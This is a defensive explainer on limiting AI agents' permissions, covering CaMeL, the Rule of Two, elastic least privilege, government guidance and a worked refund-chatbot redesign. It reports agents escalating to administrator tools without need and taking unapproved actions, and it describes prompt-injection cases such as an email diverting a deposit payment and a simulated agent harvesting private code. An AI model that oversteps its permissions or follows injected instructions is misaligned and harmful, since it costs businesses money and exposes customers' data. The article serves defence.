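- **General safety training** taught two small models to refuse harmful requests but hardly affected their choice of tools. One model's rate of unnecessary use fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
- **Written instructions** told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. They reduced the problem, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail.
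- **Training on this specific choice** rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for moving too early to powerful ones. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, including tools that fail once and then work, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. Even with the improvement, the agent would use a powerful tool unnecessarily in 27% of scenarios. A company with a narrow-purpose chatbot can simply not give it the powerful tool. The benchmark matters more for general assistants, which sometimes need such a tool.

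### A rule outside the model

If an agent needs a dangerous tool, ordinary software can check each call before the tool runs. Suppose Ines manages an events company whose agent reads emails from venues and pays their deposits. She asks it to pay the deposit that Harbour Hall requested. The model responds with a structured request that names the payment tool, the supplier, the bank account and the amount. Software outside the model then compares the request with a rule such as this one:

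The agent may pay a deposit without approval if the supplier is on the approved list, the bank account matches the one in the accounts system, the amount matches an unpaid invoice and is no more than £500, and the day's payments would total no more than £2,000. If the supplier, account and invoice match but the payment would exceed either limit, Ines must be asked. All other deposit payments are refused.

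The software first looks up the rule for the requested tool and refuses the call if there isn't one. It then checks the recipient by looking up Harbour Hall's bank account in the accounts system. It must not take the account number from the email, because the sender controls that text. Next, it checks the amount against the invoice, the £500 limit and the day's total. If every check passes, it makes the payment. Otherwise, it asks Ines or returns a refusal to the model, which can explain the problem but can't change the result.

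Suppose an attacker's email gets the model to request a £450 payment to a new account. The software checks the amount and the account but doesn't use the email's wording. The amount is under the limit, but the account doesn't match the record, so the software refuses the payment.

Progent, a system published in 2025, uses rules that list the tools an agent may call and the permitted values for each. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that Progent can narrow an agent's rules automatically but needs approval to widen them.

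Checking one call at a time misses attacks that depend on what the agent did earlier. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that records how information moves between agents, tools and databases to catch these attacks. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database in advance and writes rules about which paths are permitted. For example, a rule could require Ines's approval for any payment after the agent has read an outside email. In tests that included AgentDojo and InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection.

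The enrolment example shows that an agent can exceed its permissions without an attacker prompting it to, contrary to what Ji and colleagues assume. A rule blocks a forbidden call whether or not an attacker prompted it.

Another method is to hide a dangerous tool until the agent needs it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises an email. The agent doesn't need to send or delete messages, so the software leaves those tools off the list it gives the agent. The sending tool appears only when the task requires it and a trusted check has confirmed the recipient, and text inside an email can't count as that confirmation.

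The software also prefers safer ways to complete a task. It adds up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A read-only step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or external action 4. The company sets λ according to how cautious it wants to be, and the software picks the route with the lowest score. At the default setting of λ = 2, one irreversible action adds 8 to the score, so the software will take up to seven extra read-only steps to avoid deleting a file.

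In tests with seven commercial and open models, this method stopped all injected calls to the hidden tools. The protection failed when Iyer and Babu let attackers forge the trusted confirmation. The method also doesn't check what the agent does with a tool once the tool is visible. This would be a serious gap for Ines's agent, which has a legitimate reason to pay Harbour Hall but could still send the money to the wrong account, so the company would need the payment rule as well.

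The software also has to check whether the recipient is allowed to receive the particular data being sent. Confirming that the address is genuine isn't enough, because the attacker's address in PipeLeak was genuine.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding steps to a task. One of its two models reads Ines's request, but never the emails, and writes a short program to carry out the request. For the Harbour Hall deposit, the program might find the venue's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.

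The other model reads the email and extracts those two values. It has no tools, so it can't follow an instruction in the email to forward every customer contract. The program has no step for forwarding contracts, and the email can't add one because the first model wrote the program without reading the email.

The attacker can still try to corrupt a value. An email could cause the second model to return the attacker's account number, which the program would then use in a payment that Ines did request. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may see it. The labels stay with the data when the program copies or combines it. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. For example, a rule could block any account number that came from an email, or require Ines to confirm it.

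The same labels limit where private data can go. If the program reads a contract that only Ines and one venue may see, the software can stop any part of it from being emailed to anyone else. This works even if a model has summarised the contract, because the summary inherits the contract's label.

In a revised version of their study, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. They had reported 67% for CaMeL in the first version. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text as the unprotected agent, which makes each request more expensive.

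If the rules and labels are right, the guarantee covers which actions run and where data flows, but not whether the agent's answers are true. An email from Harbour Hall could still make the agent tell Ines that a room holds 300 people when it holds 200.

Planning in advance is harder when the next step depends on what the agent finds. If Ines writes "do whatever the venue asks in its email", the first model can't write the program without reading the email, which would expose it to any instructions an attacker had put there. In 2026 Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner writes out the possible branches before the agent sees any web page. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. A malicious page could still steer the agent into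 the wrong branch, but it couldn't add a new one.

A narrow-purpose chatbot may not need the full CaMeL design. If every order enquiry follows the same three steps, a programmer can write those steps once and use the model only to interpret the question and word the reply. The company then gets most of CaMeL's protection without a model that writes programs.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler test in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

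- It processes input that the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent, or the company should have another reliable way to check its actions. The rule extends the lethal trifecta because the rule's third property covers harmful changes as well as leaks.

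A company can apply the rule to a list of tools in a few minutes, without testing a model. Ines's agent has all three properties, since it reads outside email, can see contracts and makes payments. She could remove its access to the contracts, require approval for payments, or have it read only messages that an employee has checked.

An agent with two of the properties can still do damage. Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things are dangerous together, even without private data. Even if Ines removes the contracts, a fraudulent email can still make the agent pay the wrong person. Meta had marked this combination as safe in its diagram, and changed the label to "lower risk" after the objection.

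An agent with private data and the power to change things can also cause harm without any untrusted input. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents chose administrator tools after ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. The rule is useful for finding agents that need more protection, but following it doesn't make an agent safe.

The definition of a "session" also matters, because an agent could read private contracts, give up its access to them, and then start reading outside email while the contracts' text is still in its conversation. An attacker could then exploit that text through instructions in an email. Parkinson and colleagues treat each property as still present until the system deletes both the conversation and anything the agent has stored, so starting a new chat isn't enough if the agent's memory carries over.

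### Fixed permissions or permissions for each task

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it a fixed set of permissions, which an administrator can read, test, and check for changes. But people tend to grant more permissions than the work needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, and a vendor's analysis that found accounts used only 1% of the permissions they had.

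Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, for every code repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to fix the code, which requires write permission.

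Surapani and colleagues argue that software should decide whether to permit each tool call when it is made, by checking whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and whether the text that prompted the call came from someone entitled to request it. Their review includes two problems among the main unsolved ones: enforcing permissions while the agent is running, and limiting what it accumulates through many calls that are each permitted. For example, an agent allowed to read one customer's record at a time can still copy the whole database if nobody tracks how many calls it makes.

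In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege" as a compromise. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a boundary set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. When the time limit passes or the budget runs out, the agent loses the extra permissions, regardless of what the model outputs.

The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to breaking the Rule of Two:

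price per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) for all borrowed permissions

Here *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* is 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties and 3 if it has two. The software refuses any request that would add the third property, however much budget is left.

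Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then borrows write access for another six uses 93 units, including a small addition for the repeated request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The agent can see these rates in advance, which might encourage it to choose the narrower plan.

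Parkinson and colleagues also simulated a prompt-injected agent that tried to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget ran out. The budget limited how much it could read, and the fixed ban on combining all three properties stopped it from publishing the code. Time limits alone would not have prevented a leak, since the attackers who used Drift's token exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

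This is a proposal with a simulated example, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond to the prices. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the written instructions that Yang and colleagues tested had a limited effect. The time limits and the ban would work even if the prices had no effect on the model.

Fixed permissions are better for most narrow-purpose chatbots because their job rarely changes. The company can still limit each conversation to the verified customer's own orders. A general assistant that switches between tasks such as reading email and editing code benefits more from temporary permissions, but its owner also has to maintain and secure software that can grant and revoke them reliably.

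### Refusals, delays and tired approvers

Security software can make an agent so frustrating that people turn the protection off. The rate of wrongful refusals varies widely between designs. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart from each other, wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless tasks that used several tools and completed up to 34% fewer tasks. SEAgent rarely flagged harmless tasks in the same tests. If Ines's agent handled 50 such tasks a day, a 20% error rate would mean ten interruptions.

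Rules based on a company's records also block legitimate requests when the records are out of date. If Harbour Hall changes its bank, the payment rule will reject its new account until somebody updates the accounts system. Loosening the rule for every venue would be a mistake, because a fraudster would also claim to have a new account. Ines needs a way to verify the change by telephone instead.

An automatic check usually adds little delay. Ji and colleagues measured about the same response time with and without SEAgent. Waiting for a person takes much longer, so Ines's rule requires approval only above a limit.

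Too many requests for approval may also make the approvals worthless. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" is likely to miss the rare request that should be refused. In the simulated attack, the system combined 22 requests into one message asking for access to 22 private repositories, although the task only required summarising public issues. An owner would find that message much easier to judge than 22 separate requests.

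The request should also come from the software's own records, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls any explanation the agent writes.

### From the benchmark to a company's own system

CaMeL, Progent and SEAgent got their best-known security results on fixed collections of attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong on such tests, so a 0% attack success rate does not reliably predict how a defence will perform against other attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because better wording alone can't get past a rule about bank accounts. An attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, a wrong label, or a tool that bypasses the check. Amazon's sandbox allowed a bypass when it blocked websites but not domain name lookups.

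Researchers also know every task in a benchmark when they write the rules, whereas a company's employees keep coming up with new tasks that its existing rules may block. The benchmarks' tools are mostly simulated, with tidy data and few users. Real systems have shared accounts, forgotten integrations and customer records with missing fields, any of which can cause wrongful refusals or leave a route unchecked.

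A company can measure both problems before it relies on a set of rules. It can run the rules for two weeks in a mode that records decisions without blocking anything, then have an employee review every call the rules would have refused. If Ines's agent made 700 calls and the rules would have refused 21 legitimate ones, the rate of wrongful refusal would be 3%, and she could see which rules caused it. During the trial, the agent should not have access to anything the rules are meant to protect, so payments should go to a test account.

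The company also needs testers who know the rules and try to get around them. They should repeat each attack at least 25 times, as CAISI did, and write new attacks when the old ones fail. They should also record how serious each successful attack was, because an average can hide the difference between an agent that sends a harmless email and one that pays a stranger.

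## Official guidance, worked through for a refund chatbot

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries advised companies to give AI agents narrow access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Their advice agrees with the experiments, in which limits outside the model held up better than the model's own refusals. But the agencies give almost no figures. A shop that wants its chatbot to pay refunds still has to decide how much the chatbot may pay, whose orders it may read and how quickly someone must be able to shut it off.

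### What the six agencies recommend

CISA (2026) announced the guidance, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires. One example is a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings.
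- Design and configuration risks come from insecure setup, such as checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not intend. An agent whose job is to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- Structural risks come from connecting agents to tools and to each other, so that one fault spreads.
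- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which person or program caused an action.

One of the agencies' scenarios involves a company agent similar to a refund chatbot, which sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier and grants it broad access without reviewing what it needs. An attacker takes over the tool. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions made when it started up, the attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

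To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent that isn't on a register of approved ones. Credentials should expire when the task is done. The company should grant the minimum access for the task and recheck that access at every request. It should also log the agent's tool calls and any change to its permissions, and keep the agent from writing to those logs.

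The agencies are less clear about which jobs an agent may do. In their introduction, they write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." In their conclusion, they recommend "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. They set no threshold for "low-risk" but advise companies to judge each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and whether it can be undone.

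### NIST's questions and OWASP's list

In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as how a company should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how it can link an agent's action to the person who authorized it. Their planned project would start with agents that work inside a company, such as those that manage calendars or analyse security data. Agents that serve the public might come later, so a shop should not wait for NIST to publish a model design for a refund chatbot.

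NIST's *Back to the Future*, written by two of the paper's authors, discusses the comments they received. It criticizes companies for letting agents borrow a person's login, giving agents keys that never expire, and asking people to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. It says companies can fix much of this with existing standards.

OWASP's list is easier to use as a checklist. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced ten risks, but a simple refund chatbot avoids several of them:

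| OWASP's risk | What it could mean for a refund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A prompt injection gives the chatbot a different task. |
| Tool misuse | The chatbot pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the chatbot's access to read other customers' orders. |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker gets in through the chatbot's supplier or an add-on. |
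| Unexpected code execution | Little risk if the chatbot can't run programs. |
| Memory and context poisoning | Little risk if every chat starts with an empty memory. |
| Insecure communication between agents | Doesn't apply to a single agent. |
| Cascading failures | Limited if no other system acts on the chatbot's output. |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The chatbot's convincing summary leads a clerk to approve a false claim. |
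| Rogue agents | The chatbot acts against the shop's interests without any attacker. |

More than 100 people contributed to the list, and the reviewers included staff from NIST and the European Commission, according to OWASP (2025). Some contributors, including Katz of Tenable, work for firms that sell agent security.

### Legal force and later versions

None of these documents is binding. The six agencies say their guidance is general, is not legal advice and creates no liability for them. The NIST paper is a draft, and OWASP's list comes from a volunteer community. But a shop in the European Union has a legal duty to protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, whether or not it follows this advice.

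The joint guidance has changed little since May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and last modified it in September. The wording differs slightly, but the advice on low-risk tasks remains. Britain's NCSC added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had approved. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace that advice. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents.

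NIST's project is moving slowly. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, but it hasn't yet written the project description. The centre has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and the project's page is now called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so a search for it may need both terms.

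OWASP published its agentic list in December 2025. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its companion list for language-model applications and still referred readers to the agentic list. The new edition ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency (too much power for the job) third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition.

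### A shop whose chatbot can refund anything

Katrin runs an online kitchenware shop with 40,000 customers. In the past year they placed 120,000 orders worth €60 on average, so the shop takes in about €20,000 a day. Its chatbot answers delivery questions and pays refunds. It uses Katrin's administrator login, which can read every order, and its refund tool accepts any order number, any amount and any bank account. The shop's payment account usually holds about €90,000.

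An attacker who took over this chatbot could read all 40,000 customers' records and empty the payment account with a single refund. Katrin has told the model to help customers only with their own orders, but Tenable's travel bot did not follow similar instructions.

The six agencies advise companies to consider simpler solutions before using an agent. For Katrin, that could be a refund button on the order page, without a language model. She keeps the chatbot because many of her refunds are partial and need some explanation, such as a refund for one broken glass in a set of six. She then redesigns it in eight steps.

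### Default logins and the chatbot's own identity

The supplier set up the chatbot with a test shop and an "admin" account that has a simple password. Katrin first deletes both and requires a second factor for every remaining account that can change the chatbot's settings. She also asks the supplier for a list of its support accounts, because they may not appear in her settings. The agencies treat strong authentication as a prerequisite for deploying an agent.

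Her second step is to stop the chatbot from using her login. While it uses her login, the logs record its actions as hers, and she can't change her password without breaking the chatbot. Her developer creates a service account for the chatbot, with tokens that last fifteen minutes. The account can call only two services, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. The refund service holds the payment company's key, so a thief who copies everything on the chatbot's server doesn't get the key.

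These steps make a break-in less likely and easier to trace, but they don't yet limit the damage it could do. If the new account can still look up any order and request any refund, an attacker who controls it can reach the same 40,000 records and €90,000.

### One customer's orders

In the third step, the developer ties every lookup to the signed-in customer. The order service now requires both the chatbot's token and proof of the customer's login. It takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that person's orders. If the model requests another customer's order, the service returns "not found". The service checks both credentials at every request, which avoids the outdated permissions in the agencies' scenario.

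The chatbot receives the items, their prices, the delivery status and any earlier refunds, but not the card number or the full address.

Some customers buy without creating an account, so they can't sign in. The server emails a code to the address on the order and, once the customer enters it, shows the chatbot only that order. It never sends the code to an address typed into the chat. Attackers took over Instagram accounts by having codes sent to addresses they supplied that way.

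A successful prompt injection in a customer's own chat now exposes the records of one customer instead of 40,000. But the chatbot can't help a man whose sister ordered his birthday present, so he has to contact Katrin's staff.

### Refunds of up to €50

The fourth step limits refunds. The refund service pays automatically only if the order belongs to the signed-in customer and the money goes back to the card or account used to pay for it. The total refunded on one order can't exceed €50 or the price paid, and the total for all customers can't exceed €2,000 in any 24 hours. Anything larger goes to Katrin's staff for approval.

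The limit has to apply to the whole order, because a customer could otherwise split a €200 refund into four €50 requests. The daily limit needs a rolling 24-hour window. If it reset at midnight, an attacker could take €2,000 at 11:55 pm and another €2,000 ten minutes later.

Simultaneous requests can cause a similar problem. Suppose the chatbot has already paid €1,960 when two customers each request €40. If the service checks both requests before it records either payment, both pass and the total reaches €2,040. The service should therefore reserve the money before paying. Each request also needs a unique number so that the service doesn't pay the same refund twice if a connection fails and the chatbot tries again.

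Katrin based the €2,000 daily limit on her records. On a normal day the shop pays about 20 small refunds averaging €30, or €600 in all, and after Christmas that triples to €1,800. The limit covers the busy season but is rather loose for the rest of the year, so she added an alert at €1,000.

### Outbound destinations

In the fifth step, the developer blocks all outbound connections from the chatbot's server except those to the model provider and the shop's own services. The developer also blocks lookups of other domain names. The chat window displays no outside images and allows links only to the shop and the courier's tracking page. Mascellino reports that the NCSC similarly recommends denying network access by default and listing the exceptions.

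This does little about an attacker who types to the chatbot and reads its replies. It matters more if someone breaks into the server, which handles the records of about 150 signed-in customers a day. An intruder with their own account at the model provider could get the records out by sending them to that account. The NCSC suggests checking outgoing traffic with a program called a proxy, tailored to the service it protects. Katrin's proxy could refuse any request to the model provider that doesn't use the shop's own account.

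### A log of every tool call

The sixth step is logging. The order and refund services record the time, the chatbot's identity, the customer, the tool, the values requested and whether the request passed. The chatbot can't open the log, so an attacker who controls the chatbot can't erase the evidence. The entries leave out card numbers and the text of the chat, which may contain things a customer should not have typed.

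The huge, repetitive logs that the agencies warn about are mainly a problem for agents that work through long chains of reasoning. If each of Katrin's 150 daily conversations leads to four tool calls, the services write 600 entries a day, or 219,000 a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's entries take up less than half a gigabyte.

Katrin keeps the log for a year. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how a similar attack began.

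A log is of little use if nobody looks at it, so besides the €1,000 alert, Katrin gets a message whenever someone changes the chatbot's permissions or one customer requests more than five orders belonging to other people within an hour. One or two such requests don't trigger a message because they are probably typing mistakes.

### Tests before launch

In the seventh step, the developer tests each limit on a copy of the system with invented customers and a test payment account:

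| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sign in with the supplier's original password | Refused |
| Use the chatbot's token without a customer's login | No records and no refund |
| Sign in as one test customer and request another's order | "Not found" |
| Request €30 twice on the same €80 order | The service pays once and sends the second request to staff |
| Request €50 on each of 41 orders within a day | The service pays 40 and sends the last to staff |
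| Request €40 twice at the same moment, with €1,960 already paid | The service pays one |
| Contact an unlisted website from the chatbot's server, and look up its name | Neither request reaches the outside server |
| Disable the chatbot's account during a conversation | The next tool call fails |

The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results of current agent tests, and that gaps in these tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Katrin's tests avoid much of this problem because they check ordinary code. She still needs to test the model for wrong answers and prompt injection, but if the model fails, it can no longer expose the whole customer list. The developer repeats all the tests after every update to the chatbot or the services behind it.

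Katrin also follows the agencies' advice to increase the chatbot's independence gradually. For the first month, it only answers questions about orders. In the second, it prepares refunds and a member of staff approves each one. It starts paying small refunds by itself only if staff have corrected very few of those it prepared.

### A way to revoke access

The last step is a plan for switching the chatbot off. The NCSC advises companies to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. It also advises them to include in the blast radius any API keys, OAuth grants, signed-in sessions and SSH keys, which programs and administrators use to log in to servers. Katrin therefore keeps a list of every credential the chatbot has and where to cancel it.

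If an alert looks serious, she first turns off automatic refunds using one switch in the refund service. She then disables the chatbot's account, ends its sessions and blocks its server from the network. After that, the developer replaces any key that an intruder might have copied and saves the logs. Customers see a contact form in place of the chat window.

A fifteen-minute token can keep working after Katrin disables the account, unless the services check at every request whether it has been cancelled. She finds out by running a drill and timing how long tool calls keep working after she disables the account. Her deputy must also be able to carry out the plan, since an attack may well begin while she is asleep.

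### Records and money exposed

These are the largest losses an attacker could cause through the chatbot, assuming the new limits work:

| What the attacker controls | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, as a customer with three orders | 40,000 customers' records and €90,000 | The attacker's own records and €150 |
| A copy of the chatbot's credential | 40,000 customers' records and €90,000 | Nothing without a customer's login |
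| The chatbot's server for one day | 40,000 customers' records and about €110,000 | Up to 150 customers' records and €2,000 |
| The chatbot's server for three days | 40,000 customers' records and about €150,000 | Up to 450 customers' records and €6,000 |

Before the redesign, an intruder on the server can cause growing losses because the shop's daily takings of €20,000 keep refilling the account. After the redesign, an intruder on the server can use only the logins of customers who chat during the attack. Most of the refunds would go back to those customers' own cards, so the shop would lose money but the intruder would gain little.

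Nearly all of the reduction comes from the customer check and the refund limits, so if Katrin could take only two steps, she should choose those. The other six mainly affect how likely an attack is, how long it lasts and whether she can reconstruct it. A revocation plan alone would not have saved the €90,000, because a single refund could have emptied the account before anyone saw an alert.

### What can still go wrong

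A customer who received six intact glasses can still claim that one arrived broken, and the chatbot has no way to check. A refund for a false claim is a good example of what one reader wrote in a comment on NIST's post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

In theory, fraudsters who used the whole allowance every day could take €730,000 a year, but they would trigger the €1,000 alert on the first day. A more careful group could stay below it. Honest refunds come to €600 on a normal day, so the group could take another €400 a day with eight false claims of €50, which adds up to €146,000 a year.

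Katrin can make this much harder by allowing each customer only two automatic refunds a year. The group would then need about 1,460 customer accounts, each with real purchases. Every month, she should also compare the chatbot's refund total with last year's, because a slow increase won't trigger a daily alert. Some false claims will succeed anyway, as they did when her staff handled every refund.

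Fraudsters could also use up the daily allowance on purpose, forcing honest customers to wait for staff. A thief who knows a customer's shop password can read that customer's orders through the chatbot, as they could on the website. All the limits depend on code that may contain mistakes, as Meta's did.

### Too cautious, too general or too expensive?

Read literally, the advice to use agents only for "non-sensitive" tasks would rule out almost every support chatbot, because even a delivery address is personal data. That is arguably too strict for a shop, since the agencies wrote mainly with government, critical infrastructure and defence in mind, where a mistake can do far more harm than a wrong refund for a broken glass. A shop can more easily follow their advice on gradual deployment by having the chatbot only answer questions at first, then letting it issue small refunds, and leaving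 large ones to staff.

Relaxing the limits on access would be harder to justify. CISA's December alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports that attackers now use AI agents to break into more organizations, and faster, but still exploit the same kinds of weakness as before. It urges companies to apply least privilege. A small shop that once escaped attention may therefore face more attempts, but narrow permissions still limit what each one can achieve.

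The complaint that the guidance is too general is partly fair. The agencies don't suggest how long a short-lived credential should last or how large a refund needs approval, but they could hardly set limits that suit both a shop and a power company. Katrin worked out her own limits from a year of refund records, and OWASP's list helped her rule out risks that her chatbot doesn't have.

Another reader of NIST's post, from the software project Atsign, objected that guidance won't stop companies from adopting bad habits, because those habits are the fastest way to get an agent working. The reader wants the safe option to be the easiest one. Atsign offers a product for that purpose, but the overly broad defaults in ServiceNow's example agent and Amazon's starter toolkit support the argument.

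Cost is an obstacle for a small firm. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, a second agent to check the first, and cryptographic proof that an agent's code is unmodified. A shop with eight employees can't run all of that, and a chatbot with two tools hardly needs it. If Katrin's eight steps take a developer twelve days at €600 a day, they cost €7,200. They pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of a €90,000 loss by at least 8 percentage points, without counting the harm to 40,000 customers.

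A shop that can't afford this can remove the chatbot's refund tool. The chatbot then collects the details, and an employee pays the refund. At two minutes each, 30 refunds a day take an hour. A shop that rents a finished chatbot can't rewrite its code, but it can ask the supplier to demonstrate the customer check, the refund limits and the off switch. If the supplier can't, the shop should not connect the chatbot to its payment account.

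### How many companies follow this advice?

The available survey figures cover the problem better than the use of these controls. TechInformed cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, a security firm with a commercial interest in the subject. In the survey, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about, and 65% reported an agent-related incident in the previous year. Neither figure shows how many companies give agents their own identity, limit their access or practise shutting them off.

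Self-reported answers are also hard to interpret. A company can report only the incidents it noticed, so a company with good logs may report more incidents than a company without logs. Respondents may count anything from a wrong answer to a stolen database as an "incident", and the employee filling in the questionnaire may not know what permissions the company's agents have. Salesloft had passed its customers' security questionnaires before the Drift thefts.

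Inspecting real settings gives better evidence. The study of GitHub workflows that Parkinson and colleagues cite did this without asking anyone. Researchers could do the same for chatbots at a random sample of companies, with the companies' consent. They would list each chatbot's permissions, request one test customer's record while logged in as another, and measure how long it takes to revoke access.
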